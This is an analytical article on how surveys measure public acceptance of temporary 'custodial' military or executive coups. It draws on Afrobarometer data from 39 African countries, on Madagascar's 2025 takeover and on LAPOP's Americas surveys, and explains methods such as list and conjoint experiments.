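# Public support for custodial seizures of power and the conditions that produce it

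## What is a custodial seizure, and how is public support for one measured?

A custodial seizure is an unconstitutional taking of power by people who claim to hold it on the public's behalf, and only until they have solved a stated problem such as corruption, an insurgency, a rigged election or a deadlocked parliament. The army, president or other group making this claim is called the custodian, or guardian. Political scientists study public support for these seizures mostly through opinion surveys. "Support" can mean several different things, so they have to be careful about what each survey measured.

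Thailand's 2006 coup is a military example. The army removed the elected prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, and promised elections, which it held in December 2007. The other main type is the self-coup, in which a sitting elected leader suspends or overrides the legislature, the courts or the constitution. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru carried one out in April 1992. He closed Congress, called the closure temporary and cited a guerrilla insurgency as justification, according to the LitCharts study guide to *How Democracies Die*.

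Much of the thinking on custodial seizures draws on the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, who coined the term "promissory coup" in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). In a promissory coup, the leaders present the removal of an elected government as a defence of democratic legality and publicly promise to hold elections as soon as possible. By her count, promissory coups made up 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% afterwards. "Custodial seizure" is a wider term that includes self-coups, which Bermeo treats separately as "executive coups". It would also include a junta that promised to leave once it had beaten an insurgency and never mentioned elections.

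A seizure is custodial if its leaders make the promise, whether or not they keep it. The officer who led Fiji's 2006 coup ruled by decree for more than seven years and then won the election himself, yet Bermeo (2016) codes the coup as promissory in the *Supplemental Material* to her article. She codes Thailand's 2014 coup as non-promissory because its leaders made no reference to a future regime. Slow erosion differs from both because an elected leader who gradually weakens the courts and the press through votes and decrees never asks the public to accept an open break with the constitution.

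### Five things called support

Support for military rule, in the strict sense, is approval of government by the army as a system, rather than as a response to a particular emergency.

Conditional acceptance is narrower. It means agreeing that a takeover is legitimate or justified if a stated condition holds, such as elected leaders abusing their power. Someone can accept the principle and still believe the condition has never been met in their own country. Approval of a particular takeover therefore needs its own measure, since it depends on what people think of the leader who fell, the soldiers who replaced him and the events in between.

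The remaining two concern what people do. Some people demonstrate in favor of a takeover. Far more acquiesce, which means only that they do not resist it. They may acquiesce out of enthusiasm, but also out of fear, exhaustion or the belief that resistance would fail.

Imagine a market trader called Awa, in a country whose army deposed the president last year. She strongly disapproves of army rule but agrees that soldiers may remove a president who steals an election. She thinks last year's takeover was wrong because, in her view, this president had stolen nothing. She still went to the victory rally because her traders' association was taking attendance, and she has done nothing against the new government since. A survey question about army rule would place Awa among its firmest opponents, while a question about removing a president who steals an election would place her among the people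 ready to accept a coup. Anyone who judged by attendance at the rally would think she admired the junta.

Many people probably hold both of Awa's first two opinions. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, argue that many Africans reject army rule but would welcome soldiers who removed a bad leader and went back to barracks. Afrobarometer, a network that polls in some 39 African countries, asks a separate question about each opinion in *African insights 2024* (2024). News coverage does not always preserve the difference. Afrobarometer's respondents could agree that a takeover is "legitimate" when elected leaders "abuse power for their own ends". BNN Bloomberg's *Most Africans would accept coup to oust bad rulers survey shows* (2024) reported this as the view that the military "should take over" if rulers are not acting in their citizens' interests, which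 turns permission into a demand and makes the condition much easier to meet.

### Direct questions and sampling error

The simplest method is to ask people directly whether they approve of army rule. Direct questions work well for general attitudes because pollsters can repeat the same wording across countries and years and compare the answers. These questions measure the opinions people are willing to state to an interviewer.

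Every such figure carries sampling error, because pollsters interview only some of the population and two random samples will give slightly different results by chance. For a percentage *p* from a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is widest when *p* is 50%. At 50%, the margin is 2.8 percentage points for 1,200 people and 2.0 for 2,400, the same margins that Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting* gives for its national surveys. If 45% of a sample of 1,200 agree with a statement, the range is about 42% to 48%. If pollsters drew many samples and calculated the range for each, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true figure.

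Small groups have much wider margins of error. For 200 respondents from one region, the margin is about 7 points, so an apparent regional difference may well be due to chance. Afrobarometer also clusters its interviews to save money, with eight in each sampled area. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so the real margin is probably somewhat wider than the one calculated from the formula.

The margin-of-error formula assumes that the people interviewed were selected purely at random and that each answered a fair question truthfully. If any of these assumptions is false, the margin doesn't indicate the size of the mistake.

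Afrobarometer's samples leave out people in prisons, hospitals and student dormitories, and occasionally areas that conflict or insecurity has made inaccessible. Where soldiers have taken power in the name of fighting an insurgency, the surveys may therefore miss the people who live with that insurgency. Telephone polls reach only people with telephones. This hardly matters in South Africa, where Afrobarometer's *South Africa telephone survey FAQs* (2024) puts mobile coverage above 99%, but it could matter a great deal in a poorer country.

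Petitions and crowds are the extreme case of self-selection, because everyone in them chose to take part. To avoid this problem, a guide to consulting citizens from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) requires random selection, with every citizen having an equal and known chance of inclusion. Larger numbers don't correct for self-selection. A petition with 100,000 genuine signatures would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points if it were wrongly treated as a random sample, but it would still include only people who wanted to sign. A crowd of 600,000 in a country of 30 million adults is 2% of the adult population. It shows that at least that many people turned out, but not what the other 98% think. It may also show that some participants care intensely, since marching takes time and can be dangerous.

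Question wording is another source of error that a poll's margin of error does not cover. For example, "Should the army rescue the country from corrupt politicians?" assumes that the politicians are corrupt and that the army's intervention would be a rescue. Doubling the sample would only give a more precise estimate of how people respond to that slanted question.

Hypothetical questions are the usual way to measure conditional acceptance, but even fairly worded ones have a related problem. A question about leaders who "abuse power" asks respondents to assume the abuse occurred. In real life, people usually disagree about whether it did, and the deposed leader's voters will deny it. Respondents also fill in whatever the question leaves open, such as how long the soldiers stay or whether anyone dies. The answers are therefore a much weaker guide to how people would judge an actual coup than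 to which principles they accept in the abstract.

Polls after the event ask about a real takeover rather than an imagined one. But by then respondents know how it turned out, the new rulers may control the broadcasters, and an honest answer may feel dangerous. Preference falsification, a term the economist Timur Kuran introduced in 1987, is stating a view one does not hold because the true one seems risky or unwelcome. The risk extends beyond juntas. Afrobarometer's *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (2026) found that in 25 of 38 countries fewer than half of citizens felt "completely" free to say what they think. General caution does not prove that people lie to interviewers, and researchers have tested for false answers directly, for instance in Tunisia.

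### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone to admit to it. The researcher randomly splits the sample into two groups. People in the first group read, say, four harmless statements ("I own a bicycle", "I visited the capital this year") and report only how many are true of them. People in the second group do the same with a fifth, sensitive statement added, such as "I think the army was wrong to remove the president".

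Suppose the first group's mean is 2.1 and the second group's is 2.5. Because chance decided who went where, the two groups should be alike in bicycles and journeys, so the harmless statements should contribute about 2.1 to both means. The other 0.4 comes from the fifth statement. A person who holds the sensitive view adds one to the count and a person who does not adds nothing. The average addition is therefore the share of people who hold it:

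2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4, or 40%.

The researcher learns that about 40% disapprove of the takeover and, in most cases, cannot tell whether any given respondent is among them.

Imai (2022), in *Item Count Technique*, sets out the three assumptions under which this subtraction gives an unbiased estimate:

- **Randomization.** Chance alone assigns people to the groups.
- **No design effect.** The sensitive statement does not change how people answer the harmless ones. A respondent so alarmed by the fifth statement that she undercounts the other four would break this.
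- **No liars.** People count the sensitive statement truthfully.

Researchers can check the first assumption by comparing the groups' other characteristics, and the second with a statistical test. They cannot test the third in the same way because, as *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) points out, nobody observes the answers to the sensitive item or knows the true answers, and the method would be unnecessary if anyone did.

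The third assumption may not hold, because the privacy is imperfect. If all five statements apply to a respondent, a truthful answer of "five" reveals that the sensitive one does. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, note that such people may answer "four" instead. Designers try to prevent this by including a statement that almost nobody would endorse. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023), which used the technique to estimate how many people had thought of leaving their partner, included abduction by aliens. No respondent endorsed every statement, and the difference between the two means, 1.40 and 1.86, implied that 46% had considered a break-up.

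Researchers can partly check a list experiment by also asking the same people the sensitive question directly. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) explains that among those who openly say yes, the two groups' means should differ by exactly 1, because everyone in that subset should count the extra statement. This works only if nobody falsely says yes. If the sensitive statement is "I approve of the takeover", people living under a military government may falsely tell an interviewer that they approve, and the check can then fail even though they answered the list honestly.

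Hatz and Randahl examine a harder case, in which different groups hide opposite views. Suppose that in the capital 10% of people hide their disapproval of a coup because they fear the police, while in the deposed president's home region, which has the same population, 10% hide their approval because they fear their neighbours. The direct poll would overstate approval in the capital and understate it by the same amount in the home region. These errors cancel out in the combined total, which would match the list experiment, so a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that people had answered freely. In Hatz and Randahl's simulations, estimates of misreporting did shrink towards zero in this way. They urge researchers to work out beforehand which groups might hide which views, and to analyse those groups separately.

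List experiments are also imprecise. If 1,200 people are split into two groups of 600 and the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error around the 40% in the example is roughly 11 points, compared with at most 2.8 for a direct question to the whole sample. Careless respondents can also bias the estimate. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a four-item list and 2.5 on a five-item list, which adds 0.5 to the difference between the groups' averages. If a tenth of the sample did this, the estimated support for a view that nobody held would be 5%. Ahlquist, a political scientist who tested the standard estimators by simulation, was concerned with small amounts of respondent error like this. List experiments are therefore better at detecting large amounts of concealment than at measuring rare opinions.

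### Vignette and conjoint experiments

List experiments estimate how many people hold an opinion, so researchers use vignette experiments to learn what changes those opinions. In a vignette experiment, randomly assigned groups read different versions of a short scenario about a takeover and then judge it. One group might read that the army removed a president during a recession, while another reads the same text with an added sentence saying that the president had cancelled the next election. If 35% of the first group and 50% of the second call the removal justified, the added sentence raised acceptance by 15 points, give or take sampling error. Researchers use the same design to study crisis framing, the presentation of a situation as an emergency that ordinary procedures cannot handle.

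Random assignment makes this good evidence of cause and effect, at least for what people say about a story. The 50% figure is less reliable because it comes from one invented president in one invented country, and respondents read about him without the rumours, rival broadcasts and party loyalties that surround a real coup. The added sentence may also change more than the researcher intended. Readers who learn of a cancelled election may infer that the president is also corrupt and violent, and respond to that.

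A conjoint experiment varies many features of a takeover at once. Respondents see two takeovers side by side and choose the more acceptable one. A computer picks each feature at random: who seizes power, the reason given, how long they promise to stay, and whether the supreme court agrees. After thousands of choices, the researcher can compare, for example, takeovers with a promised term of six months and those with a promised term of three years. If respondents chose the six-month takeovers 56% of the time and the three-year ones 44% of the time, the shorter promise raises the chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, averaged over all the other features.

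That is useful for a custodial seizure, which combines a custodian, a problem and a promise. But when respondents must choose one of two takeovers, exactly half of all the takeovers shown are chosen, however much people dislike them. Even someone who thinks every coup is a crime has to pick the less objectionable one. The 56% therefore shows how much the promised term matters, but not how many people would accept either takeover.

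## How many Africans would accept a military takeover when elected leaders abuse power?

About half of them say they would, at least in principle. The figure comes from a question that Afrobarometer first asked in Round 9, the ninth of its continent-wide surveys. Between late 2021 and mid-2023 its interviewers spoke face to face with 53,444 people in 39 countries. They read out two statements and asked which was closer to the respondent's own view:

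- The country's "armed forces should never intervene in the country's political process".
- It is "legitimate for the armed forces to take control of government", on the condition that this happens "when elected leaders abuse power for their own ends".

On average, 53% chose the statement that a takeover can be legitimate and 42% chose "never". The other 5% agreed with neither or gave no answer.

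The 53% is an average of 39 national percentages, with every country counted equally, so Seychelles, with about 100,000 people, affects it as much as Nigeria, with more than 200 million. Weighting by population would probably lower the average by a point or two, mainly because only 41% of Nigerians accepted a takeover.

### Differences between countries and age groups

Acceptance varied widely by country, from 82% in Mali to 22% in Seychelles. More than half of respondents accepted a takeover in 24 countries and said "never" in 13, while neither answer had a clear majority in Ethiopia or Mauritius. Opposition was highest in Morocco and Uganda, where about 65% said "never". Seychelles had the lowest acceptance partly because nearly a quarter of its respondents took neither side.

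Some of the highest figures come from countries that had just had a coup, where the question was no longer hypothetical. Six of the 39 countries had coups between 2020 and 2023. Afrobarometer interviewed people in Niger and Gabon before their coups, and in Mali, Guinea and Sudan after theirs. Burkina Faso had two coups in 2022, the second during the interviews.

| Country | Coups | Interviews | Accept a takeover if leaders abuse power | Reject military rule |
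|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | July 2023 | June 2022 | 67% | 44% |
| Gabon | August 2023 | November–December 2021 | 66% | 70% |
| Burkina Faso | January and September 2022 | September–October 2022 | 66% | 25% |
| Mali | August 2020 and May 2021 | July 2022 | 82% | 18% |
| Guinea | September 2021 | August 2022 | 68% | 57% |
| Sudan | October 2021 | November–December 2022 | 58% | 50% |

The figures for Niger and Gabon are more useful for judging what people think before a coup, because neither country yet had a junta that people might praise or fear. Both figures were well above the average. But high acceptance in a survey doesn't mean that a coup is coming. About as many people would accept a takeover in Tanzania (68%) and Côte d'Ivoire (69%), and neither country is on Yekple and Mitkov's list of African coups since 2020.

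Gabon also shows that a large majority against army rule, the other opinion in the table, can disappear soon after a coup. Before the coup, 66% of Gabonese accepted a takeover by the army and 70% rejected government by the army, so at least 36% held both views. By 2024, a year after the coup, only 21% rejected military rule, according to Africa in Fact's *Citizen perspectives on security, the state and military rule*. Perhaps many Gabonese changed their minds once they had a military government they preferred to the old one. Some may also have become more careful about what they told an interviewer.

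Among respondents aged 18 to 35, 56% would accept a takeover, compared with 47% of those over 55. Afrobarometer suggests the gap may exist because older people remember life under military rule. That is plausible, but if it were the main reason, the gap would probably be at least as large when people are asked about military rule itself. It is four points rather than nine, as 65% of younger respondents and 69% of those over 55 reject military rule.

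### Accepting a takeover while opposing army rule

Afrobarometer measures support for military rule by asking whether people approve or disapprove of several ways to govern a country, including one in which "the army comes in to govern the country". In Round 9, 66% disapproved of army rule, while 53% accepted a military takeover when elected leaders abuse power. These figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents must have both accepted a takeover and rejected army rule.

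The real overlap is larger. Afrobarometer reports that 30% of all respondents would tolerate an intervention but oppose continued military rule, while 20% would tolerate an intervention and also favor military rule. That leaves about 3% who accept a takeover and have no clear opinion on army government. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| Share of all respondents | Oppose military rule | Favor it or have no clear view | Total |
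|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a takeover if leaders abuse power | 30% | 23% | 53% |
| Do not accept one | 36% | 11% | 47% |
| Total | 66% | 34% | 100% |

Awa, the market trader who opposes army rule but would let soldiers remove a president who stole an election, is among the 30% who hold this combination of views. The largest group, at 36%, wants neither a takeover nor an army government.

Thirty percent of respondents oppose military rule but would accept a takeover when elected leaders abuse power. They are a majority of those who would accept a takeover (30 ÷ 53, or about 57%) but a minority of those who oppose military rule (30 ÷ 66, or about 45%).

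Yekple and Mitkov seem to have confused these two percentages. They write that 56% of the people who oppose military rule support coups against leaders who abuse their power. If that were right, 37% of all respondents (56% of 66%) would hold both views, but the published figure is 30%. Allowing for rounding, between 44% and 47% of those who oppose military rule accept a takeover, and between 55% and 58% of those who accept a takeover oppose military rule. The 56% falls in the second range. Yekple and Mitkov may have averaged the percentages country by country, which would give a slightly different answer, but this is unlikely to have added ten points or more.

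The error affects their argument because they use the 56% to show that Africans who oppose army rule would nonetheless call in the army against bad leaders. With the corrected figure, a large minority of those opponents hold this view. Their count of countries also looks wrong. They find majority support for such coups in 14 countries, ten fewer than in Afrobarometer's published results. Their more general claim, that accepting a coup is different from wanting soldiers to govern, holds up well, since most people who accept a coup oppose army rule.

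### Has acceptance grown?

Afrobarometer interviewed 50,961 people in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025 for Round 10, its most recent complete survey. It began Round 11 in July 2026.

*Democracy* (Mattes, Peeraullee and Visser, 2026) reports that 65% of Round 10 respondents rejected military rule, down 11 percentage points over a decade. Opposition to one-person rule and one-party rule also fell, to 79% and 76%. The paper counts people as "committed democrats" if they prefer democracy to any other system and reject all three alternatives. Only 36% now qualify, ten points fewer than a decade ago, and the share ranges from 8% in Mali to 64% in Zambia. In Gabon it fell by 37 points. The paper attributes the decline largely to worse opinions of government performance.

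Most of the fall in opposition to military rule seems to have happened between two survey rounds. In the 30 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed throughout, the share rejecting military rule fell from 76% in 2011/2013 to 65% in 2021/2023 (Round 9), and ten of those eleven points came after Round 8 (2019/2021). The all-country average then barely moved, from 66% in Round 9 to 65% in Round 10, although the two rounds covered slightly different countries. Afrobarometer's September 2026 press release, *International Day of Democracy*, describes Africans as "increasingly open" to authoritarian government, especially by the military. That is true of the decade as a whole, but the averages seem to have levelled off since Round 9.

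The earlier fall in opposition to military rule was also widespread. At the start of the decade, majorities in all 30 countries rejected military rule. By Round 9, rejection had dropped by at least four points in 23 of them. Mali and Burkina Faso had the largest falls, but rejection also fell by 27 points in Côte d'Ivoire, 19 in Cameroon and 18 in Ghana, none of which had a coup in those years. In Morocco, rejection rose by 12 points.

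There is much less evidence on whether conditional acceptance has grown, because Afrobarometer has asked about it in only two rounds. Graphic Online's *Unpacking how Africans feel about military regimes*, a columnist's analysis of Round 10 data for the 36 countries where they were public, puts acceptance at 51%, though this isn't an official Afrobarometer average. The difference from the earlier 53% is small and the set of countries changed, so it doesn't show that acceptance has fallen. Acceptance did rise in some countries, including Ghana, where it went from 40% in 2022 to 51% in 2024.

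Graphic Online also reports that, among people who would accept a takeover, 62% say democracy is preferable to any other kind of government and 72% want to choose leaders through elections. Among all respondents, the figures are 64% and about 75%. Willingness to accept a coup against an abusive leader is therefore almost unrelated to support for democracy or elections.

One explanation is that people see such a coup as a way of rescuing democracy, which is how custodians present it. Another is that many respondents have no firm opinion and choose between the two statements almost at random, which would also make those who chose the takeover resemble everyone else. Random answers can't be the whole explanation, because the answers vary with people's views of military rule. In Round 9, about 45% of those who opposed military rule accepted a takeover, compared with about two-thirds of everyone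 else (23 ÷ 34).

### How long may the soldiers stay?

A custodian promises to leave, so it matters whether people who accept a takeover expect it to be temporary. In Round 10, Afrobarometer added a question about what the military should do if it took over the government: restore civilian rule as soon as possible, return to it gradually, or rule for as long as the military thinks necessary.

Graphic Online reports that 71% of people in the same 36 countries wanted civilian rule back, either immediately or gradually. Among those who would accept a takeover, 70% wanted this. About 36% of all adults would therefore accept a takeover and also want civilians to govern again (70% of the 51% who would accept one). The other 15% would accept a takeover but either would let the soldiers decide when to go or had no opinion.

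Yekple and Mitkov analysed the same question in 22 countries and concluded that many Africans support a "brief corrective reset". The 70% figure is stronger evidence that people want the soldiers to leave eventually than that they want them to leave soon, because it combines "as soon as possible" with "gradually". A gradual return has no deadline, so a junta could postpone elections three times and still claim to be returning power gradually.

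South Africans divided almost evenly over how soon civilian rule should return after a military takeover. allAfrica's *Withdrawing From Democracy?*, a summary of Afrobarometer's 2025 survey there, reports that 32% wanted it restored as soon as possible, 34% preferred a gradual return, and 27% would let the army rule for as long as it thought this was good for the country. The survey also found that 61% accepted a takeover if leaders abused power, up from 53% in Round 9. Another summary, allAfrica's *Democracy On Shaky Ground in South Africa*, reports that 61% called elections the best way to choose leaders. The two shares add up to 122%, so at least 22% of South Africans must hold both opinions.

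South Africa is one of the few countries where more people now approve of military rule than oppose it, by 49% to 42%. Only 9% approved in 2002. Afrobarometer's *Minorities of South Africans support democracy, oppose military rule* reports that supporters had never before outnumbered opponents in more than 25 years of surveys there.

The question does not mention how long the army would govern, and some of the 49% of South Africans who approve of military rule evidently imagine a limited period. Only 27% would let the army stay as long as it liked, and about 7% did not choose any of the three answers, so at least 15% of adults approve of the army governing but want it to hand power back.

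In Round 9, 30% accepted a military takeover but opposed military rule, while another 20% supported both. Some of that 20% probably also want the soldiers to leave, so the 30% figure may understate how many Africans would accept a custodial seizure and expect it to end.

### How the wording affects the answers

All respondents heard the same two statements, so the survey can't measure how much any particular phrase changed the result. We can still infer the likely direction of the effect.

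The statement about a takeover assumes that elected leaders have abused power. This probably raises acceptance, since in a real crisis many people would dispute that they had. But some respondents may have been thinking of their own government when they answered. In Round 9, 38% thought that most or all officials in the president's office were corrupt.

The statement also doesn't define abuse or specify who judges whether it has happened. Yekple and Mitkov take abuse to mean things like rigging elections, breaking constitutional rules and suppressing dissent, but respondents could have had something else in mind, such as stealing public money. They could also assume that they would agree with the judgment. An opposition voter may be thinking of the current president and a government voter of the last one, but the survey records the same answer for both. In practice, the officers who want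 to take power usually decide whether the abuse is serious enough, and acceptance would probably be lower if respondents were told this.

The two statements are also lopsided, because the only alternative to calling a takeover legitimate is to say that the army should "never" intervene, even in the most extreme emergency. People who would accept a coup only against a president who was massacring civilians have to choose the same answer as people who would accept one over a corrupt road contract. Respondents also can't say that they want the courts, an election or mass protests to deal with an abusive leader first. Offering these remedies would almost certainly draw some people away from the takeover option.

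How far support for a takeover would fall if the survey question added "after the courts have ruled" or "if elections have failed" depends on whether people think courts and elections work. Afrobarometer's *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies*, which covers Round 10, reports that 74% want to choose their leaders through elections but only 38% trust the body that runs them. In Round 9, 45% thought elections worked well for removing leaders who don't do what people want, and 50% thought they did not. More people trusted the army (61%) than the courts (47%). The added wording might therefore change fewer minds than it would in a country where people had more confidence in courts and elections.

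The question doesn't specify when the soldiers would leave, which could raise or lower the share of people who accept a takeover. People who imagine a few months of army government might no longer agree if the question specified ten years. Others may have chosen "never" because they assumed that soldiers don't leave, and a firm date could change some of their answers. Since most people who accept a takeover want civilian rule back, an open-ended takeover would probably be less popular than the one in the question.

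The condition also covers only one of the reasons custodians give for seizing power, namely that leaders "abuse power for their own ends." A government that can't defeat an insurgency or end a recession may be failing without any such wrongdoing. The 53% figure doesn't measure how many people would accept soldiers removing an honest but ineffective president because of an emergency.

Together, these features make the 53% figure more likely to overstate than understate how many people would accept a takeover once they had considered who would judge the abuse and what else could be done about it. Approval of a real coup could still be 53% or higher, because success, relief and fear can all change what people say afterwards, and Gabon suggests that the change can be large.

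### Madagascar before the takeover of October 2025

Afrobarometer asked these questions in Madagascar in late 2024, less than a year before soldiers took power. *In Madagascar, citizens want democracy but willing to accept military intervention* (2025) reports that 60% of Malagasy people accepted a takeover if elected leaders abused their power, while 40% said the army should never intervene. It also found that 64% rejected military rule. In Round 9, 64% had accepted a takeover and 60% had rejected military rule. Sampling error could explain most or all of both changes, and neither suggests that support for a coup was growing.

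In Madagascar, 60% of adults accepted a military takeover if elected leaders abused power, and 64% opposed military rule. At least 24% must therefore have held both views, and as many as 60% could have. In South Africa, a similar share, 61%, accepted a takeover, but only 42% opposed military rule. Reporting only the acceptance figures would make the two publics look alike, even though Malagasy respondents were more likely to oppose military rule.

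Their commitment to democracy was weaker than the 64% might suggest. Only 53% preferred it to any other system, 13% said a non-democratic government could sometimes be preferable, and 33% said it did not matter what kind of government they had. Someone in the last group might reject military rule when asked about it directly but still see little reason to defend an elected president.

In October 2025, large youth-led protests broke out in Madagascar over water and electricity cuts, unemployment, corruption and the cost of living. President Andry Rajoelina went into hiding, and on 14 October military leaders announced that they had taken control. They promised to form a civilian government and hold elections within two years. Afrobarometer published its findings the next day.

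The 60% had agreed that the military could take over when elected leaders abuse power for their own ends, which is narrower than approving the 2025 takeover in advance. Corruption fits that condition, but power cuts and unemployment may result from incompetence or poverty. Someone who accepted the principle in 2024 could reasonably have thought in 2025 that Rajoelina was a bad president who should lose the next election. The survey also did not ask about a president who had already gone into hiding, and his absence might have made a takeover seem more acceptable even to people who had answered "never".

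The survey is more informative about the promise to leave. If the army took over, 45% wanted it to restore civilian rule as soon as possible, 35% preferred a gradual return and 20% would let it rule for as long as it thought necessary. So 80% wanted the soldiers to hand power back, as the new rulers said they would. A two-year wait would probably satisfy most of those who wanted a gradual return, but many of the 45% may have expected an election within months.

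## Which grievances lead people to call a takeover justified?

Afrobarometer asks about leaders who abuse their power, which is only one of the grievances custodians cite. The AmericasBarometer, a series of surveys that Vanderbilt University's LAPOP Lab has run across the Americas since 2004, covers several grievances separately. Interviewers say that some people think a military coup can be justified in certain circumstances, then ask whether one would be justified "when there is a lot of crime" or "when there is a lot of corruption". The 2008 questionnaire also included high unemployment, high inflation and a lot of social protests, according to Pérez (2009) in *Crime and Support for Coups in Latin America*.

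Like Afrobarometer's question, these questions measure conditional acceptance, but respondents don't have to choose between a takeover and "never". They can reject a coup as a response to crime and still accept one for another reason.

### Crime, corruption and unemployment

Answers vary widely between countries. The table draws on Pérez for 2008, *When Do High Levels of Corruption Justify a Military Coup?* (Bell, 2012) for 2010, *Should We Be Alarmed That One-in-Four U.S. Citizens...* (Zechmeister, 2018) for 2016/17, and *Spotlight on Tolerance for Military Coups in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Grujic, 2022) for 2021.

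| Survey round | Grievance | Countries | Lowest share justifying a coup | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Crime | 14 | Uruguay, 36% | Guyana, 71% |
| 2010 | Corruption | 23 | Argentina, 21% | Belize, 58% |
| 2016/17 | Crime | 19 | United States, 23% | Jamaica, 59% |
| 2016/17 | Corruption | 18 | Argentina, 23% | Jamaica, 53% |
| 2021 | Corruption | 18 | Uruguay, 20% | Peru, 53% |

In 2008, most respondents in eight of the 14 countries said that crime would justify a coup. Honduras had the second-highest share, 65%, and its army removed the president in June 2009. But the shares in Guyana and Mexico were about as high or higher, and neither country had a coup.

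Grujic reports that the share of people in Latin America and the Caribbean who justified a coup over corruption fell from 52% in 2004, when the surveys began, to 37% in 2018/19, then rose to 40% in 2021. The set of countries changed over time, but Grujic found the same pattern in those that LAPOP had surveyed throughout.

In the 2016/17 round, respondents in 18 countries answered questions about both crime and corruption. On average, 38% said crime would justify a coup and 37% said corruption would. Crime had the higher figure in 13 countries, including Ecuador (40% to 32%), while corruption had the higher figure in Canada (44% to 36%). Many of the other gaps are small enough to be sampling error. The 2008 and 2010 figures can't be used to determine which reason is more persuasive, because the years and countries differ.

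Most individuals also seem to give the same answer for both grievances. *Support for Coups in the Americas* (Cassell, Booth and Seligson 2018) uses surveys from 2004 to 2014. Its *Supplemental Online Appendices* sort 158,802 respondents by a score of 0, 50 or 100, apparently the average of their answers on crime and corruption. Half justified a coup in neither case (a score of 0), 34% in both, and 16% in only one.

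Americans drew much sharper distinctions in a wording experiment that LAPOP ran in October 2013. LAPOP recruited 996 adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Zechmeister reports that about 5% said a coup would be justified if unemployment were high, about 20% if there were a lot of crime, and nearly 50% if there were a lot of corruption.

LAPOP ran the experiment mainly to find out whether people understood the question. It randomly assigned respondents to one of four wordings. One was the standard question, another specified that the army would take over the US government, a third explained that a coup meant removing the president by force, and the fourth included both clarifications. Clearer wording made little difference. Support for a coup over crime was 20% with the standard wording, 12% when the question mentioned removing the president by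 force, and 17% with both clarifications. LAPOP made nine comparisons with the standard wording, so one statistically significant result could easily have arisen by chance.

The differences between grievances are more informative than the levels. People who do paid tasks online aren't a random sample of Americans, so the 50% who said corruption justified a coup is no guide to national opinion. But every respondent judged all three grievances, so whatever makes these people unusual affected all three answers. The gap between 5% for unemployment and 50% for corruption therefore shows that the same people consider corruption a much better reason for a coup.

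Even so, a gap found among these volunteers may not be the same size in the whole country. In LAPOP's nationally representative US survey of 2017, 28% of respondents said corruption would justify a coup and 23% said crime would. Corruption also ranked above crime in the experiment, but by about 30 points rather than about 5.

Zechmeister suggests that "a lot of" crime or corruption makes people imagine a more extreme breakdown than "high unemployment" does. Respondents may also doubt that soldiers can create jobs but easily picture them arresting gangsters or corrupt ministers. Corruption is also a charge against the politicians a coup would remove. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

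Zechmeister also argues that the US figures need not cause alarm, partly because most Americans don't think conditions are so extreme. This is convincing for crime, since only 13% felt unsafe in their neighborhood in 2017, but less so for corruption, because 45% thought more than half or all of US politicians were corrupt. She points out that this was the third-lowest figure in the Americas, but people deciding whether their own country has "a lot of corruption" probably don't compare it with other countries.

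### Who is most likely to justify a coup?

Using data from 122,348 respondents in 21 countries, Cassell and colleagues estimated how the likelihood of justifying a coup varies with people's attitudes and circumstances. Each figure below is the percentage-point difference in that likelihood between two people who are alike on everything else in the model. For attitudes, it compares the highest possible score with the lowest.

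| Characteristic | Difference in the chance of justifying a coup |
|---|---|
| Trust in the armed forces | +20 |
| Feeling unsafe in one's neighborhood | +8 |
| Being a woman | +2 |
| Belief that corruption is widespread | 0 |
| Approval of the president | −7 |
| Ten more years of schooling | −7 |
| Support for the political system | −11 |
| Agreement that democracy is the best form of government | −14 |
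| Being 40 years older | −15 |

The model explains only 8% of the variation in people's answers, so it would poorly predict whether a particular person would justify a coup. Differences between countries explain little of the rest, since about 95% of the variation is between people within the same country and year.

Trust in the army is more strongly associated with calling a takeover justified than any other attitude is. Pérez found the same in the 2008 data on crime, where the coefficient for trust in the army was nearly three times that for perceived insecurity. He also found that people trusted the army more than the police in every country he compared except Chile and Uruguay, with a gap of 27 points in Mexico. People who think the police have failed may see the army as the obvious alternative.

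Trust in the army doesn't seem to reflect a general willingness to overthrow governments. When Cassell and colleagues ran the same model on a question about joining a group that wants to remove an elected government by violent means, people who trusted the army were slightly less likely to approve. They accept removal by soldiers in particular, which suggests that who takes power matters as well as the grievance.

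LAPOP also asks whether a president may close Congress and govern without it, a self-coup, when the country faces "very difficult times". In 2021, El Salvador had the highest acceptance of a self-coup among 18 countries, but the second-lowest acceptance of a military coup over corruption, at 29%. Its president, Nayib Bukele, was one of a group of anti-establishment leaders who, according to *2023 Pulse of Democracy* (Lupu, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024), used their popularity to weaken democratic institutions with the public's approval. Salvadorans who liked him had little reason to want the army to replace him.

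The zero for corruption is surprising, given how many people say that corruption would justify a coup. Bell also found, in the 2010 survey, that people who thought corruption was common among officials were no more likely than others to justify a coup over it. But people who had been asked for bribes were more likely to, and the association was stronger the more kinds of official had asked. Those who thought the government was fighting corruption were less likely to justify a coup. Bell calls experience of bribery the "single greatest predictor", although age and education have larger coefficients in his results.

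A country's level of corruption is also a weak predictor of coup acceptance. Bell found only a slight tendency for acceptance to be higher where Transparency International rated perceived corruption as worse. Uruguay had one of the cleanest ratings and Venezuela the worst, yet about a third of people in each would have justified a coup.

In 2008, recent crime victims were only slightly more likely than everyone else to say that crime would justify a coup (54% versus 52%). In Pérez's model, fear of crime was slightly more strongly associated with justifying a coup than victimhood was.

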